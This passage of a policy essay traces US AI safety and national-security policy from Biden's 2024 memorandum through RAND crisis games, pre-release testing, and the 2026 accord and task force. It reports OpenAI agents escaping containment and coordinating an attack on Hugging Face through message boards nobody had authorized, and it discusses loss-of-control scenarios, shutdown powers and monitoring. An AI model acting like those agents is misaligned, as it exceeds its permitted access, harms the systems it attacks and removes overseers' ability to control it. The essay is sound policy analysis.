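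The Biden White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gave the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two advanced models before their release. The tests would measure whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", or automate the building of other models with such abilities. The last two concerns, which are about losing control of AI, came almost directly from safety research.

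Other agencies received secret versions of the same task. The NSA had 120 days to develop classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency, was to test models' knowledge of nuclear and radiological weapons, modifying the models if necessary to improve their performance. Safety researchers recommend that step because testing an unmodified model can underestimate what a determined user could obtain from it.

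Biden's definition of AI safety covered malicious use, accidents and "unintended behavior of AI models". He also told the Pentagon and seven other agencies to prioritize AI safety research, which could include interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. JASON had asked for much the same kind of research in 2017.

The memorandum's effect is harder to judge. The AI Safety Institute had signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, so the memorandum partly formalized an existing practice. The 180 days also ended under Trump, in April 2025. In January 2025, Shaw pointed out in *The National Security Memo on AI* (2025) that Trump could rescind the memorandum on his first day. Trump revoked the 2023 order that day but left the memorandum in force for another 16 months.

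### RAND's testimony and crisis games

On March 25, 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND testified before the Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity panel. He asked the senators to imagine that a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent in the field. In *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) argued that AGI might suddenly produce a decisive weapon, shift the balance of power between countries more gradually, or help amateurs build weapons of mass destruction. It might also act on its own, outside any government's control, and the race to build it could itself cause a war.

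Mitre gave a talk with the same title on June 10 in the speaker series of SMA, a Pentagon program that brings outside research to military commands. He compared AGI to a team of geniuses working together, according to SMA's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). The two dated appearances are firm evidence that the ideas were presented to Congress and to a defense audience.

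RAND also ran crisis games for officials, using a modified version of its "Day After" exercise, the kind of game the Highlands Forum had played in the 1990s about attacks on power and telephone networks. Players act as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president, and have two hours to recommend a response. By Girven's count, RAND ran 52 sessions in about a year, with nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. That is around 13 players a session.

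RAND's "Robot Insurgency" scenario dealt with a crisis that AI systems might be causing themselves. Another was about biological weapons. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reported on ten sessions in which 119 officials, analysts and specialists responded to a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. A game can teach a senior official something that a report would not, if only because the official has to spend two hours on it. But RAND's published accounts describe only what players recommended during the game, not what they did back at work.

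The closest thing to an official action is a clause in the annual defense act that Congress passed in December 2025, which told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of advanced AI, including AGI. Mitre had testified to the Senate committee that helps write the act and asked it to take AGI seriously as a defense problem. But no public document connects the clause to him, and by then many others, including the heads of the AI companies, were telling Congress that AGI was near.

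RAND has paid for much of its AI work with gifts, including some from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. JASON studies questions that its sponsors bring, but in this case RAND and its donors chose the question and then invited the officials.

### "Superintelligence Strategy"

Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. No agency had commissioned the paper, but all three already had good access to the Pentagon. Schmidt, the former head of Google, had chaired the Defense Innovation Board and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Wang ran Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor. Hendrycks advised Scale AI and Elon Musk's xAI. He also directed the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that has received several million dollars from Open Philanthropy.

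*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a policy of deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness, modeled on nuclear strategy. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called the deterrent Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They argued that if one country came close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, its rivals would be in danger whether that country kept control of the system or lost it. The rivals would therefore threaten to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks on its computers and, if necessary, with strikes on its data centers. Knowing this, each country would hold back from racing for dominance.

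Critics doubted that sabotage would work. When Hendrycks presented the idea on a forum for AI safety researchers in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (2025), a reader objected that cyberattacks rarely disable anything for more than days or weeks. American companies also have dozens of large data centers, and better AI would improve their defenses. Nuclear deterrence works because nobody can stop the missiles, and a threat that only delays a project is much weaker. Hendrycks and Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that powerful countries would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so governments should try to make those threats stabilizing. That is a reasonable forecast, but it doesn't show that the threats would deter anyone.

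The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the nonprofit's lobbying arm, urged policymakers to carry out the strategy, but there is little sign that they did. In July 2025 Trump's AI Action Plan described a race for "global dominance," the kind of contest the paper had warned would invite sabotage. Trump's later orders to protect American AI from theft and to collect more intelligence on foreign AI are consistent with the paper, but governments had spied on rivals' technology and guarded their own long before 2025.

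### The Federation of American Scientists' fellows

On October 26, 2026, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which published JASON's reports when the Pentagon would not, announced a class of AI safety fellows. FAS's *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) describes them as working to turn ideas into policy on subjects such as how the government evaluates the models it uses, biosecurity, and the supply of people who can keep AI safe. FAS had 3,700 applicants. It is unclear who paid for the program.

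FAS's policy entrepreneurship fellowship aims to produce detailed proposals that officials could adopt. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which also received money from Open Philanthropy, has instead placed fellows in federal agencies and congressional offices since 2022. These fellows can draft memos that officials have to act on that week, but the memos belong to the office, and outsiders seldom learn who wrote them. FAS's fellows will probably find it easier to show what they proposed but harder to get anyone to act on it.

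The class is too new for any official act to have followed from it. As with the Defense Science Study Group, the organizers may have to wait years to learn whether it mattered. The first AI fellows, including those Horizon placed in 2023, had less time because the main executive order on AI lasted 15 months.

### Mythos and the order of June 2026

Unlike advisory groups, companies could offer knowledge of their own unreleased models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026), Anthropic and the administration at first tried to restrict access to it. Experts soon realized that other companies, including some in China, had similar models or would soon have them.

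On May 5 several developers agreed to let a Commerce Department center test their models before release, according to the consultancy EY. The center was Biden's AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration had renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An early draft of a Trump executive order called for companies to give 90 days of access to a model before release. Trump planned to sign the order on May 21 but postponed the ceremony that day, saying he did not like "certain aspects" of it. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders had reportedly called him (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The order he signed on June 2 calls for a month of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

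The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) makes the review voluntary, and the NSA decides which models are powerful enough to qualify. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), the order gives several agencies 60 days to design a classified process for measuring what advanced models can do and creates a clearinghouse for dealing with software flaws. The first two tasks listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* concern protecting the computers of the Pentagon and other security agencies.

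Anthropic's disclosure gave officials a reason to act, and other companies' objections helped cut the 90 days to 30. This is the best evidence in the period that companies affected an official decision. EY reports that White House officials also worried about the effect on innovation, so the companies were not the only reason the order was weakened. The companies paid for this advice themselves, and almost none of it is public. Anthropic also set up a national security advisory council of former officials in August 2025, but its members advise the company, not the government.

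Anthropic had less success when it tried to set limits by contract. In February 2026 it insisted that the Pentagon not use Claude to run autonomous weapons or to conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth answered that only the Pentagon could set such rules and declared the company a "supply chain risk." The dispute went to federal court, and Trump sided with the Pentagon in his next directive on AI.

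### The break-ins of summer 2026

The White House was monitoring the attack on Hugging Face by July 23, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026). According to FAS, hundreds of OpenAI agents had coordinated the attack through message boards that nobody had authorized them to use. Within about a day, members of Congress had a bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would let federal authorities force the shutdown of an AI model (*OpenAI 代理失控釀網攻，白宮提「AI 強制關閉」法案*, TechNews, 2026, citing Reuters). Other companies then disclosed similar incidents, often weeks or months late, and sometimes only because independent researchers had found them.

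On September 29 Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a one-page accord at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing," including outside evaluators and oversight by an independent board. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the accord as Washington's response to an alarming series of safety failures. The companies promised to have auditors check that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026).

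Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it contains no penalties. Companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that the accord was only "a start."

The president then set up the task force and named it the Super Intelligence Force. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and told the companies to report incidents. It has a 120-day deadline (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

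At a meeting on November 12, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents. The members also discussed how banks, energy firms and emergency services could report attacks without fear of being sued (Constantin, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, 2026). On December 3, the task force's chairs and company leaders set deadlines for four of the accord's goals. The companies have until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

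Critics pointed out that the government's cybersecurity agency is not on the task force. Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that experts feared the group would have trouble working with the companies that run power grids and hospitals.

The incidents are the most likely cause of the accord, given their timing. The June order had dealt mainly with what hostile people might do with a powerful model, whereas the accord deals with what models do without being told to. But some officials were worried about this before July, since Klare lists evidence of rogue behavior by models among the reasons for the June directives. The companies also had their own reason to sign, because bills in Congress would have imposed much stricter rules. The incidents probably explain why Trump acted that September, and the companies' interests help explain why he asked for so little.

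Safety researchers had predicted this kind of failure for years. When the incidents happened and officials needed a remedy quickly, they turned to outside evaluators, incident reports and shutdown powers, all of which researchers had already proposed.

### What remains of the 2024 memorandum

On June 5, 2026, three days after the executive order, Trump signed a memorandum that rescinded Biden's. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), called Biden's memorandum outdated and accused it of burdening agencies with "ideological mandates." The new memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), never uses the word "safety."

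Some of the substance remains. Trump requires the AI his agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable," and he defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence," the 2015 paper that accompanied the open letter the Pentagon later quoted to JASON, uses "control" in almost the same sense. Agencies must also prioritize research on these qualities, develop standard testing methods, and plan a range for trying out AI systems.

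US officials no longer have a duty to test AI models to protect the public. Biden had told civilian and nuclear officials to examine advanced models regardless of who would use them, and to report to the president every year. Trump's memorandum covers only the AI that security agencies develop, buy or use, and does not instruct anyone to test whether a model could help make a biological weapon or act maliciously on its own. The Commerce Department's agreements and the June order partly replace the old duty, but both are voluntary, and the order focuses on cyberattacks.

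Two former officials compared the Biden and Trump memoranda in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Michael Horowitz, who worked on Pentagon technology policy under Biden, saw more continuity than change because both presidents made human commanders responsible for what AI does. Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the NSA, emphasized that testing had moved from a civilian agency into the security agencies and their contracts. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC criticized the Trump memorandum for giving "lip service" to constitutional rights.

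Horowitz is right about the agencies' own use of AI. People worried about models the government never buys have lost more, and Nguyen's comparison describes that loss better. But even a well-written requirement depends on officials who want to enforce it, as Horowitz also stressed. He doubted anyone would trust this White House to enforce one.

### How the ideas changed on the way

Safety researchers want companies to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, partly because a thief could remove the safeguards. Biden's memorandum listed weights among the "critical technical artifacts" that foreign spies might try to obtain. Trump's memorandum directs agencies to help companies resist "malicious distillation attacks," in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. By then the purpose was to keep an American lead. Both purposes require much the same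 security measures, but distillation is a commercial and strategic problem even when the copied model is harmless.

Concern about AI misuse came to focus on weapons. Biden divided AI testing among agencies according to the weapons they knew, and RAND's pandemic game presented officials with a familiar type of crisis. Dividing the testing this way made it practical, since the National Nuclear Security Administration has people who can judge whether an AI system's answer about plutonium is dangerous. No office had comparable experience with AI systems that act on their own.

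Researchers had also warned that competition would lead developers to neglect safety. Hendrycks and his co-authors based a theory of deterrence on that warning. Officials started from the same premise but reached the opposite conclusion from the researchers in Trump's Action Plan, which used the competition as a reason to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers."

The Defense Innovation Board proposed in 2019 that people should be able to shut down a system that misbehaves. Trump's memorandum requires contracts to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that troops depend on. Nguyen described this as a ban on "kill switches" but thought the government would still be able to shut down a system that went wrong. The company that built the system would lose that ability, though it may be the first to notice a problem.

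The idea that humans could lose control of AI survived best outside the defense agencies. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, found it in California's advanced AI law, Senate Bill 53, in a federal bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and in European rules. In Washington, Biden's tests for autonomous malicious behavior came closest to the researchers' version of the idea. The 2026 accord also states it plainly, although its signers describe the danger as hacking.

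Security officials seem to find loss of control of AI easier to discuss when an enemy is involved. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes an exercise for invited guests from industry, universities and think tanks. It began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory, and the organizers then added signs of foreign interference. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) includes protecting model weights among its main recommendations.

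Recasting a safety idea in this way can secure a budget and an office to run it, but the remedy may no longer fit the problem. Better protection against spies would have done little to stop the OpenAI agents, which started inside the company's own systems and broke out.

### Who sets the agenda

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies. Critics quoted there and elsewhere said that a few wealthy donors were directing officials toward speculative catastrophes and away from existing harms such as biased software and surveillance. They also argued that licensing and testing rules would favor the largest AI companies, which could best afford to comply. The critics could cite a documented example in RAND, a donor-funded think tank that contributed to the 2023 presidential order.

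The people who run and fund such programs answer that the government is short of AI expertise and that fellows work for the offices that host them. RAND's reply about getting research to policymakers is fair, because the Pentagon has paid RAND to influence it since the 1940s, but neither reply addresses the choice of subject. Donors who pay for research on AGI and not on, say, faulty facial recognition will get more proposals about AGI, even if every researcher is honest.

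Later events weaken the stronger charge that the money controlled policy. Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day, and the network of fellows and think tanks could not prevent it. Officials returned to testing in 2026 after Mythos and the break-ins, which the donors did not cause. The money seems to have done more to train people and prepare proposals than to determine decisions.

In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Amodei replied that his company had supported Senate Bill 53, which exempts smaller developers from its main requirements. Sacks's complaint has some logic, because a company that sells itself as more careful than its rivals gains when officials are afraid. But his reported call to the president in May 2026, which weakened the rules, is much better evidence of influence than anything he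 cited against Anthropic.

The accord raises the same problem, since companies that choose their own auditors and publish nothing have considerable power over what officials learn. Nguyen, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), thought self-regulation could work if the government and other interested groups took part. The companies' best argument for this arrangement is that nobody else understands the models as well. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would weaken that argument, and Amodei himself has called for them.

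### What JASON and DARPA have published

No JASON or DARPA study of loss of control of AI since 2023 is public. DARPA's AI Forward workshops in 2023 were about making AI trustworthy, and JASON's last published judgment on AGI, a 2017 report, dismissed the fear of it. The Institute for Security and Technology's exercise and RAND's games come closest to the old closed forums, but their organizers wanted to teach officials about a danger, while JASON's sponsors usually wanted to know whether a danger was real.

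A secret JASON study of loss of control over AI may exist. The 2019 law on JASON covered the subject, and any agency willing to pay could have ordered such a study until late August 2026, five weeks after the White House began monitoring the attack on Hugging Face.
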